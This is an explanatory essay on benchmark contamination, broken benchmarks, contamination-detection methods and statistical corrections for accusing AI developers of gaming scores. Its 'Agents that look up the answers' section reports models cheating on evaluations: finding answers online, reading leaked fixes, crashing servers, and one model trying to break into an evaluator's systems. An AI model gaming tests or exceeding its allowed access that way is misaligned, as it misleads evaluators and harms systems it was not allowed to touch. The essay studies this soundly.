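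OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company estimated about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Most of these faults make scores too low, but some tests let incomplete fixes pass, which can make scores too high. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

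Developers have reason to correct faults in benchmarks, but their corrections can look self-serving. After Anthropic repaired the airline section of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 rose from 70% to 88%, while the older Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70% to 77%. Opus 4.5, the stronger model, may have gained more because it had been losing more points to bad grading. Anthropic published both sets of scores and sent its changes to the benchmark's creators, who can judge whether the corrections were sound.

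### Agents that look up the answers

An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it may use them to find a solution instead of working one out. CAISI searched its old test records for this behaviour. In hacking challenges where the model had to find a secret string, GPT-5 solved three and o3 solved one by finding the string or a walkthrough online. CAISI had never told the models not to do this. In another case, models found the string in a configuration file that accidentally contained it. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software and read how its programmers had fixed the bug. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular security flaw but instead crashed the server by flooding it with random data.

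CAISI counts all of these as cheating because they defeat the purpose of the measurement. CAISI's *Background* to the findings explains that the definition doesn't depend on whether the model understood that it was doing something wrong. That is sensible for repairing tests, but the definition doesn't cover the conduct of the company that made the model.

Cursor's June 2026 study measured how much such shortcuts can affect scores. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of them and in the project's version history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history, blocked all internet access except for installing software packages, and reran the test.

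| Model | SWE-bench Pro, web and history open | Web and history closed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Cursor Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | not stated | under 1 |

The drop is much smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. Opus 4.8 Max retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, which account for about 55 points of its score. Closing the web and the history lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of the problems whose solutions it had retrieved without help. An evaluator who reported that 63% of the score was inflated would overstate the inflation about fourfold.

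Cursor competes with Anthropic, so it had an interest in the result, and Jain's post recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. However, Cursor's own model fared worst. Cursor had also caused some of the problem itself, which matters more for any accusation. It had used an older copy of the test environment, from before the makers of SWE-bench removed the future version history, and it found that models tried to cheat more often when it told them to keep working without stopping. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official copies in one public registry may still have the same flaws. A developer that downloaded the standard version and followed the instructions could get an inflated score in good faith.

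In July 2026, UK AISI reported that all five models it checked had tried to cheat on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so the headline overstates the finding. UK AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected them. In the most dramatic case, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, but the institute had accidentally given it an impossible task.

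None of these three studies is evidence of misconduct by OpenAI, Anthropic or Cursor. The evaluators chose the tools, wrote the rules and ran the tests, and models from several companies behaved similarly. Training surely affects how often a model takes shortcuts, but a company can unintentionally encourage this by rewarding success on badly designed tasks. A case against a developer would depend on the transcripts of its own runs and on what its staff knew when they published the score.

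### An open channel, a leak and an inflated score

Yang and colleagues offer a useful way to examine such cases. For each of nine test configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, they asked whether answers could have reached the model in training, through retrieval during the test, or through a fault in the testing software. They could not rule out the route in question in any of the 27 assessments.

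They called a channel closed only if they had complete evidence that nothing could get through, and they counted missing records as unknown. They confirmed leaks in only four configurations, all in the testing software, which belongs to the leaderboard and not to the model developers. In a separate check of 40 web searches for SWE-bench tasks, seven led directly to the solution. An agent could therefore have found answers by searching, but the check is not evidence that any agent did.

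Yang and colleagues were also strict about what counts as an observed leak. The leaderboard's records listed 29 visits to websites with copies of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, but a different agent from the one under review had made them, so they left that case undecided. Their judgments are open to dispute, since the two coders initially agreed on whether there had been an incident in only four of nine configurations. They also did not establish that a leak had raised a score, which would require closing the channel and rerunning the test, as Cursor did.

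### Is a careless developer still responsible?

A reader may object, with good reason, that innocence doesn't matter, because a company that advertises a score profits from it and should answer for it whether it cheated or merely failed to check. Angulo and colleagues argue that whoever publishes a score is best placed to disclose how answers might have reached the model. This is plainly right for training data, since only the developer can search a secret corpus. The developer can also read the transcripts of its own tests.

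But a developer has several duties for a score it reports, and it can fail at one without failing at the others. It should run the checks that are reasonably available, disclose what it can't rule out, and correct the score when someone finds an error. It can't be blamed for failing to catch every paraphrase when the filters in common use miss nearly all of them. On the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose, a developer can answer "unknown" and is asked to indicate whether it could not know, did not check, or will not say. Failing to check a well-known risk is careless, and checking but withholding a bad result is worse.

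An evaluator can therefore criticize a careless company without alleging intent. "Larkspur did not search its training data for the questions, and its score is about seven points too high" is a serious criticism. The word "gamed" would make most readers think Larkspur had inflated its score on purpose.

### Telling the explanations apart

The predictions below are rules of thumb. A developer who cheats carefully could imitate many of the innocent patterns, and more than one explanation can apply to the same score.

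| Innocent path | What it predicts | What would point to deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Test items copied across the web | The model also recognizes tests its developer never reports, and rival models recognize the same items | Records of someone adding test items on purpose, especially late in training and only for advertised benchmarks |
| Data or a base model from another developer | The parent model or the original dataset has the same exposure | Exposure that begins after the handover, or a known problem that the company left in place |
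| Paraphrases and translations | Reworded items that the developer's filter would miss, and logs showing that the filter ran | Instructions to reword test questions or evade the filter |
| Synthetic data from an exposed model | The teacher model produces similar items in response to general requests | Prompts that contain test questions or ask for copies of them |
| Published training portion | Equal gains on new questions in the same format, and no recall of the official test questions | Test questions mixed in knowingly, or a false statement that the model had no such practice |
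| Practice on similar problems | Gains that often carry over to related benchmarks | A practice set that the company derived from the test itself |
| Different settings, graders or serving faults | The gap shrinks under matching conditions, and other models' scores move too | Better conditions for the company's own model only, which it conceals |
| Mistakes in the benchmark | Independent reviewers agree on the errors, which affect several companies' models | Corrections only where they help the company's model |
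| Agents that look up answers | Transcripts show the lookup, other companies' models do it too, and scores fall when access is closed | The company knew that lookups had raised its score and published it without saying so |

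## What can an outside test prove about secret training data?

Evaluators can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they must infer what it was trained on from its behaviour. A few tests do this with a known, very small risk of a false alarm. Nearly all of them rely on a random choice made before the developer collected its data. Most popular detectors lack this basis and have performed poorly.

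### Why familiarity is weak evidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and training on a text usually raises the probability of that text. A membership inference test computes a familiarity score from these probabilities and flags the text as training data if the score passes a threshold. To know how often the test flags texts wrongly, the evaluator has to know what score the same model would have given the text if the developer had left it out of training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no outsider can find this out. The training data and methods are secret, and even if an outsider knew them, training a second large model without the text would cost too much.

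Trying the test on other texts doesn't reveal its false positive rate for the disputed text. Suppose the test would flag that text as familiar in half of all models trained without it, a false positive rate of 50%. An evaluator who tests the one existing model on a thousand other unseen texts, and finds that none are flagged, would estimate the rate at zero. That estimate is wrong because it comes from a single model, while the rate that matters for the accusation is how often the disputed text would be flagged across all the models that could have been trained without it.

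Evaluators often compare the suspect text with text published after the model's training data ends. The model cannot have seen the newer text, but that text also mentions newer events and differs in topic and style. Simple classifiers can often tell the two sets apart without using the model, so a difference in the model's familiarity with them may only reflect their age. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the sets more alike but weakens the test, because the developer may have collected that source a year earlier and trained the model on neither set.

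An author could instead test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to its unpublished drafts, but other writing about the published text can skew the result. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because people wrote about him online after the books were published. Benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale, since people quote and discuss their questions.

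### Secrets chosen at random

The way out is to make the comparison part of the benchmark's design. Before release, the creators draw one string at random from a large set $X$, put it in the file and keep the other strings to themselves. Later they rank all the strings by the probability a model gives them. If the model learned nothing from the file or from copies of it, the published string has no advantage over the others, and

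$$\Pr(\text{published string ranks in the top } k) \le \frac{k}{|X|}.$$

For example, the creators of a chemistry benchmark might draw one of 10,000 strings, publish it with the questions, and decide in advance to flag any model that ranks it among the 10 most likely. This rule would flag a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark at most once in 1,000 times, however else the developer trained it. The bound holds only if the draw is random and nobody repeats the string elsewhere. Familiar canary strings fail the second condition because people quote them in blog posts. The evaluator also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. And if the developer's filter removes odd strings but keeps the questions, the test won't detect that the model was trained on them.

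*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a benchmark's answers, so the evaluator needs only the model's text output. The benchmark's creators add questions that contain an odd phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and give all of them the same randomly chosen answer letter, whether or not it is correct. A model trained on the file tends to choose that letter whenever the phrase appears.

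A single phrase is not enough for an accusation. With ten answer options, an innocent model has a one-in-ten chance of favouring the chosen letter, and in the experiments two of five clean models did. With eight phrases, each with its own random letter, the number of accidental matches follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seven or more is

$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 \approx 7.3 \times 10^{-7},$$

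or less than one in a million. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models for one pass over a marked version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. All five then matched at least seven of the eight phrases, while the clean versions matched at most one.

Those conditions were favourable, because each model had just been trained on the test. Even so, detection was less reliable on a set of open-ended instructions, where one exposed model matched only four of eight markers. A model that had not seen the test would match at least that many about 0.5% of the time. The method guarantees few false alarms, but it may miss many exposed models. It also can't help with benchmarks already in use, because the creators have to plant the markers before release.

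Verbatim extraction works on existing benchmarks and needs only text output. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it produces the rest. Since nobody drew the wording at random, the error bound is looser. Zhang and colleagues put it at roughly

$$\frac{|P|}{|U|},$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts the evaluator tries and $U$ is the set of plausible continuations, assumed to be about equally likely. Suppose that the missing half of a question about Larkspur's favourite subject, chemistry, has 20 places where its writer could have chosen among four wordings. That makes about a trillion continuations, and with 1,000 prompts the bound is one in a billion. Real wordings are not equally likely, so nobody should quote that figure in an accusation. It does show why a long, idiosyncratic passage is strong evidence and the continuation of "1 2 3 4" is none. The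 misprints that Heron reproduced are especially telling because a model has little reason to invent the same ones.

Even so, extraction doesn't show where the training text came from. The models that recited bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified could have learned them from GitHub. A failure to extract a question is also weak evidence that the model never trained on it, because training on a question can improve a model's answer even if the model can't recite the question.

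### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, noticed that many benchmarks already contain something close to a random draw, namely the order of their questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other order. A model that trained on the file may remember which question follows which. The evaluator joins the questions into one long text, obtains its probability from the model, and repeats this for $m$ random shuffles. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never saw the file, is

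$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more probable than the published order}}{m+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, $p$ cannot fall below 1%, and smaller values soon require a lot of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into 50 blocks, compare each block's published order with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the average difference is above zero. This version can reach very small p-values with modest computation, but its error rate is approximate, while the simple version's is exact.

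To check the test's power, they trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. Most of the sets had about 1,000 questions, and each set appeared between one and 100 times. The test produced p-values near zero for sets that appeared ten or more times and sometimes detected a set that appeared only twice. They then applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

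*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, reached a much harsher conclusion with the same test. At a threshold of 0.001, it concluded that every open model it checked except the base version of Gemma was contaminated, including Llama 2 and Mistral. One of its datasets, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph. If a file lists those questions together, any capable model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffle that scatters them, whether or not it was trained on the file. Gemma's base version passed, which counts against grouping as the explanation, since it should have affected that model too. An evaluator would still have to rule out this effect before accusing anyone, for instance by shuffling the paragraphs while keeping each one's questions with it.

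*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that the order test also misses questions that reach a model as paraphrases, in another file format or one at a time. Oren and colleagues designed the test for what they call benign contamination, in which a test file slips through a developer's filters. A company that copied the file by accident is therefore more likely to fail than one that shuffled or reworded the questions to hide them. A developer can also defeat random markers by finding and removing them. When a model fails, an evaluator should remember that these tests are best at catching accidental exposure.

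### How well the common detectors work

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading detectors on 25 models, mostly in cases where the training data was known. LLM Dataset Inference combines weak signs of training across many texts and compares them with results from texts the model wasn't trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same, but another language model writes the comparison texts. CoDeC tests whether examples from a dataset help a model predict further items, on the theory that they help less if the model has already been trained on the dataset.

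The detectors gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. By a count from the paper's tables, the developer had not trained on the data in roughly 220 of those cases, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored higher.

The false positives are the most worrying result for anyone planning an accusation. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had trained it on neither. The method used each benchmark's test portion as the unseen comparison set. The two portions probably differ in style or difficulty, and that difference produced the false positives. The method also used a lenient threshold, flagging any p-value below 0.1.

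The main weakness of Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was low power. With 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, it missed the training data in all 16 trials on Pythia, another family of open models. It also flagged unseen posts from the site Hacker News as training data at all four model sizes. The model that wrote the comparison texts had too little material to learn from, so a simple classifier could usually tell real passages from synthetic ones without using Pythia. When Zarzecki and colleagues used comparison texts from a generator trained on nearly the full collections, the number of correct results rose from 12 of 32 to 23, but no ordinary benchmark is large enough to train such a generator. CoDeC could distinguish broad types of data but gave nearly the same score to the seen and unseen portions of one dataset.

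Detectors do no better on data that developers add after a model's initial training, the stage at which some GPQA questions entered Soofi S's training data. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put the open model OLMo 3 through this later training on more than 2.5 million examples, held out a random sample of examples, and tested 12 detectors. A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen training example a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best detector averaged 0.529. The best classifiers with access only to the text, not the model, did about as well.

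An October 2026 study of OLMo 2 suggests that better detectors may not solve these problems, because there is often little to detect in a single document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's official training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The original developers had released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, which gave Banaei and colleagues the comparison that Zhang, Das and colleagues say outsiders lack.

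When the model saw an inserted document once, that document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training had a real effect. But even with the ideal comparison model, the main test had an AUC of 0.767 and caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, the model would never have seen more than 99% of the documents the test flagged. With eight copies of each inserted document, the test caught 79% at the same false positive rate, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

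Pooling documents helps a great deal, which is encouraging for benchmarks because they are collections. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% level had 80% power. Reaching the same power took 14 pairs with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier published version of the same model. Developers of closed models publish neither of these for comparison. Benchmark creators could at least secure the matched pairs by writing twice as many questions as they need and randomly choosing which of each pair to release.

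Without such pairs, pooling more questions can make a false conclusion look more significant. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, and papers the model had never seen became more probable too. This spillover raised log-probability per token by 0.042, nearly twice the extra 0.023 gained from including a particular paper. So if an evaluator compared a suspect model with a cleaner one, an entire chemistry benchmark might look familiar to the suspect model just because its developer had trained on more chemistry.

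### What a negative result means

A negative result can mean that the model is clean or that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate which exposures a test could have found. Let $e$ be the gap between a detector's average score on seen questions and on unseen ones, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If a developer exposed a fraction $\alpha$ of the benchmark, the average score shifts by $\alpha e$. The chance error in the average of $m$ questions is $1/\sqrt{m}$. A test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power needs a shift of 2.486 such errors, so the smallest fraction it can reliably detect is about

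$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

With $e = 0.5$ and 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable fraction is 16%. A developer that trained on 100 of the questions would probably go undetected. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the model's score on unseen questions almost exactly. If the evaluator estimates that score from 250 unseen questions, the effective sample shrinks from 1,000 to 200 and the smallest detectable fraction rises to 35%.

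Weaker detectors can miss a model that trained on most of a benchmark. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best average AUC in *WildTrace* corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.1. At that value, a test on a 1,000-question benchmark can detect training only if the model saw at least around three-quarters of the questions. If $e$ is below about 0.08, the test would often miss even a model that saw every question.

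Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is too optimistic when an evaluator uses it to decide how many questions to test. In all nine trial settings that passed their validity checks, the formula predicted 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. The detectors behaved much as expected on new data, so the more likely cause is the bell-curve approximation, which works badly for the small samples that the formula recommended (between 8 and 42 questions in one set of trials). A planner that simulated the actual test did much better, reaching 78.5% to 92% power in eight settings and giving no recommended sample size in the ninth. An evaluator should therefore treat the 16% as a rough guide and simulate the test before relying on it.

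Estimating $e$ for a closed model requires questions that the model certainly saw and similar ones that it certainly did not, and an outsider usually has neither. Without them, the evaluator can only report what the test would have detected under several assumed values of $e$.

Zarzecki and colleagues overlook that their detector, CoDeC, can miss training data when they infer from a negative result that Google's Gemma 3 models probably did not train on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. CoDeC missed the training portion of a medical exam benchmark for every medical model they tried. Gemma 3 did score lower than rival models, which gives the inference some support, but not enough to certify that a model did not train on a benchmark.

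### New questions and reworded ones

An outside tester can also ignore the training data and measure the score directly, as the university group did with its 500 new chemistry questions for Heron. Such a set is a matched twin of the benchmark if its questions are of the same kind and equally hard. The best-known early example is GSM1k, from 2024, a set of new arithmetic problems matched to those in GSM8K on how often people solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K for some model families of the time, and hardly any lower for others.

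A twin, meaning a second set of questions matched to the benchmark, can support a claim of inflation, which tests for exposure can't, but most benchmarks don't have one. Braun proposes that someone who sees only the text of a question should be unable to guess which set it came from. Assigning questions to the two sets at random before training meets this standard exactly, while a carefully commissioned twin such as GSM1k meets it approximately. Correcting afterwards for differences between the sets adds uncertainty. In one of Braun's tests, including that uncertainty raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

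Even a perfect match can't separate exposure to the original questions from honest practice on problems very like them.

Rewording each question seems to avoid the matching problem, because the reworded version keeps the same facts and answer. Opoku and Banahene (2026) audited five open models this way in *CleanScore*. They took 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and wrote two new versions of every question. They compared each model's accuracy on the public wording with its accuracy on the new versions. The comparison requires no access to training data, and for GSM8K it requires only the model's text output.

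Rewording can make a question slightly harder even for a model that never saw the original. To measure this effect, Opoku and Banahene wrote a control bank of 100 questions that had never been public and reworded those too. Any gap on the control bank must come from the rewording. They also allow for the possibility that rewording affects the real benchmark somewhat differently, by up to a chosen amount $\rho$. If the measured gap on the benchmark lies between $L_B$ and $U_B$, and the gap on the control bank between $L_C$ and $U_C$, then the part that exposure could explain lies between

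$$L_B - U_C - \rho \quad \text{and} \quad U_B - L_C + \rho.$$

Suppose Heron does 6 points better on the public wording, give or take 4, and 1 point better on the original versions in the control bank, give or take 5. The corrected difference is 5 points, and with an allowance of 2 points, its interval runs from minus 6 to plus 16. The benchmark result alone would have suggested an advantage, but the corrected result is compatible with no advantage.

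Opoku and Banahene found no advantage that met their standard for a claim in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Their rule produced false accusations in at most 0.4% of simulations without a planted advantage, but it detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% of simulated GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. Detecting it more often under such a strict rule requires a much larger audit. With 800 questions and a control bank of 200, detection on GSM8K would rise to 58%.

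A more serious limitation, which a larger audit wouldn't remove, is that training on leaked questions can also raise accuracy on paraphrases of them. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions in their public wording, repeating the training four times for each model. Compared with questions they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the original wording with a paraphrase would detect only the 6-point difference. By this estimate, it would miss about 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. For one model, accuracy rose more on the paraphrases than on the original wording, so the difference measured by the audit would have had the wrong sign.

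The problem was worse on ARC, where the new versions reworded the question but kept the answer options. A model that had memorized the correct option could recognize it in either version. A deliberate leak raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones, so the audit could not detect the leak. When the researchers also reworded the options, the gain from the leak fell to a still substantial 24 points.

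The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the exact shares may not apply to a commercial system. But the direction of the error affects how evaluators read a clean result. If Heron answers reworded questions as well as the originals, Larkspur can say that Heron doesn't depend on the published wording, but not that Heron never trained on the questions or that its score isn't inflated. A twin with new facts and answers should reveal more of a leak, though it would be harder to match.

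### What each test can support

The table gives the highest level of claim each method can support when its assumptions hold. An evaluator who tries many models or methods needs a stricter threshold than a single test would require. None of these methods can establish responsibility or intent, which require evidence about the company.

| Method | Access it needs | Control of false alarms | Highest level of claim |
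|---|---|---|---|
| Random secret string | Token probabilities, and a string planted before release | At most $k/\lvert X\rvert$ | Exposure to the file or a copy |
| Planted markers (*DyePack*) | Text answers, and markers planted before release | Exact binomial calculation | Exposure |
| Order test | Token probabilities and the published order | Exact or approximate, if the order is arbitrary | Exposure to the file in that order |
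| Verbatim extraction | Text output | Rough bound, strong for long and unusual passages | Exposure to the text, from any source |
| Comparison with randomly withheld partners | Token probabilities, matched unseen items and preferably a close comparison model | Good if chance decided which items to withhold | Exposure of the collection |
| Common membership detectors | Usually token probabilities, often with unseen comparison text | None that an outsider can verify | None alone; a reason to investigate |
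| Matched twin | Text answers and new questions | Covers sampling error but not a poor match | Inflation, if other models show that the twin is equally hard |
| Reworded questions (*CleanScore*) | Right-or-wrong results and a private control bank | An interval that depends on the allowance $\rho$ | Inflation tied to the published wording |

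## How should an evaluator allow for the number of models and tests tried?

A false positive rate of 5% applies to a single test, and evaluators usually run more than one. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models for exposure to each of 12 benchmarks and flags every result with a p-value below 5%. Even if none of the models was exposed to any of the benchmarks, about 24 of the 480 tests will be flagged by chance. If the evaluator publishes the most striking result without mentioning the other 479 tests, it accuses an innocent company on evidence that looks strong.

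### Bonferroni's correction

The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 480 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0001, so a result has to lie about 3.7 standard errors above what a clean model would produce, instead of 1.6. The chance of even one false flag is then at most 5%, however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

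Oren and colleagues note that the simple version of their order test needs a lot of computation when an evaluator corrects for many tests. Getting its p-value down to the threshold of 0.05/480 takes 9,599 shuffles per test, or about 4.6 million passes through the benchmarks in all. With 99 shuffles per test, the evaluator couldn't flag even a model that had memorized the whole benchmark file.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, had to allow for 188 model-benchmark pairs, from 47 public models and four benchmarks. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases and on newly written equivalents. They counted a pair only if the model's advantage on the originals exceeded the typical model's by more than 2.8 standard errors in both comparisons. Three pairs met this standard: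 Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B on MMLU.

Requiring two comparisons to agree is sensible, but these two aren't independent, since both use the same score on the original questions. The Bonferroni threshold for 188 tests would be about 3.5 standard errors. By the paper's error estimate, the GSM8K case reaches almost 11 standard errors on the paraphrases, while the two MMLU cases reach only about 3. An evaluator should investigate those two further before publishing anything about them.

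### A gentler correction for screening

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. The evaluator ranks the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L},$$

and flags the results ranked 1 to $r$. The evaluator chooses $q$, the share of false flags it will tolerate. With ten tests and $q = 0.05$, the calculation might look like this:

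| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.005) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7–10 | above 0.10 | 0.035–0.050 | no |

The fourth-ranked result is the last one within its limit, so the method flags the first four results, including the third, which exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni's correction would flag two results, and an uncorrected 5% threshold would flag six.

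The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that would be false if the audit were repeated many times. This suits a screening list, because if an evaluator picks 20 pairs for a closer look and one is a false alarm, the mistake wastes some staff time. The method also errs on the side of caution because, as *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it allows for the possibility that every model is clean.

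This method doesn't suit a public accusation. A company wrongly included on a list of 20 is still harmed even if the other 19 entries are correct. The verdict on one company also depends on the results for the others. In the table, the method flags the p-value of 0.019 only because three smaller ones rank ahead of it. If the other nine models had looked clean, the limit would have been 0.005 and the method would not have flagged the same p-value. An evaluator who names a single developer should therefore control the chance of making any false accusation, as Bonferroni's correction does.

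The evaluator also cannot use the less strict method and then publish only the best-known companies from the list. The 5% applies to the whole list, and a selection from it may contain a much larger share of errors.

### The comparisons nobody counts

The 480 tests are only the ones on record. Before settling on them, the evaluator may have tried several detectors, reworded a prompt, changed a threshold or dropped a subset of questions that gave odd results.

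A single detector can offer many such choices. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed one that prompts a model for selected tokens of a text, with and without similar texts in front, and counts how often the added texts help or hurt. Using open models with known training data, they compared four practical ways of selecting the tokens and varied the number of tokens and added texts. They then settled on 16 tokens and three added texts, and call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

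Suppose an evaluator instead did that tuning on the suspect model, trying four selection rules, four token counts and three text counts, for a total of 48 versions of the test. If the versions were independent, a clean model would have a 91% chance of failing at least one at the 5% level. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but nobody knows by how much. An honest evaluator who ran only one version has the same problem if a different result would have led them to choose another version.

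An evaluator who checks the p-value after each 20% of the questions, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, more than doubles the chance of flagging a clean model.

The reason for testing a model also affects how many comparisons an evaluator should count. If the university group tested Heron because its score looked too good, the group had already compared Heron with every other model on the leaderboard, and those comparisons count. They would not count if a former employee's tip had prompted the test instead.

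### How Minecraft moderators counted them

A dispute over a video game shows how to set an upper limit on the number of comparisons when nobody recorded them. Dream, a YouTuber, competed for the fastest time to finish Minecraft. Players need ender pearls from trades and blaze rods from certain monsters, and the game gives out both at random. In six livestreams in October 2020, Dream got pearls in 42 of 262 trades (about 12 would be normal) and rods from 211 of 305 monsters (about 152 would be normal).

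The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) describes a hypothetical malicious investigator who does everything possible to make Dream look guilty, and corrects the pearl result for each of the investigator's tricks.

| What the investigator might have done | Probability of such luck with pearls |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7 × 10⁻¹² (1 in 177 billion) |
| Stopped counting at the worst moment for Dream | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
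| Picked the luckiest of the 66 possible runs of consecutive streams | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Picked the luckiest of 1,000 players | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

These corrections raised the probability about 140,000-fold. The moderators looked at the rods only because of the pearls, and luck with one doesn't affect the other, so they corrected the rod result only for stopping. They then combined the two results and multiplied by 90 to account for the pairs of random events that an investigator could have chosen from a list of ten. The final probability was 1 in 7.5 trillion.

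Dream denied cheating and published a rival analysis, which Kotaku describes as allegedly the work of a Harvard statistics expert and astrophysicist. It put the odds at roughly 1 in 10 million and concluded that luck remained possible. The moderators replied that even this estimate pointed to a modified game. Luck was a poor explanation under both analyses, although their estimates differed by a factor of several hundred thousand. A good standard for an accusation is that it survives the accused party's own corrections.

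In May 2021 Dream admitted that a modification had changed the drop rates. According to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*, he said that a developer had added the change to a program he used for videos and that he hadn't known it was active. The moderators were right that someone had modified the game, but their calculation ruled out only luck, and even a much smaller probability could not have shown whether Dream knew about the change.

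An AI evaluator can use the same method. If the university group allows for 480 pairs and 20 versions of the test, it should multiply its p-value by 9,600. A p-value of one in a million becomes about 1%, which is still notable, while 0.0001 becomes 0.96, which is worthless as evidence. The moderators had a great advantage, though, because they could read the correct drop rates in the game's code, whereas no outsider knows exactly how a clean Heron would behave.

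### Related models and overlapping questions

When a detector flags three sizes of the same model, one mistake may have caused all three flags. Zarzecki and colleagues, for example, found false positives for every size of OLMo 2. The detector in that case had a 10% threshold, so an evaluator who treated the sizes as independent would have put the chance of three false alarms on one benchmark at 1 in 1,000, but the same unsuitable comparison set probably caused all three.

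Dependence between results doesn't change the average of 24 false flags, but it makes them cluster. If the 40 models are ten families of four similar versions, a chance flag will tend to hit a whole family, and the company that made it will seem to have gamed evaluations repeatedly. Benchmarks also overlap. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, so a result on one doesn't independently confirm a result on the other. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent either, and Shihab and colleagues count them as a single observation.

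Bonferroni's correction remains valid in all these cases, but it is stricter than necessary when many tests nearly duplicate one another. Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any kind of dependence, but with 480 tests it makes every limit about 6.8 times stricter.

### Screening first, then confirming on fresh questions

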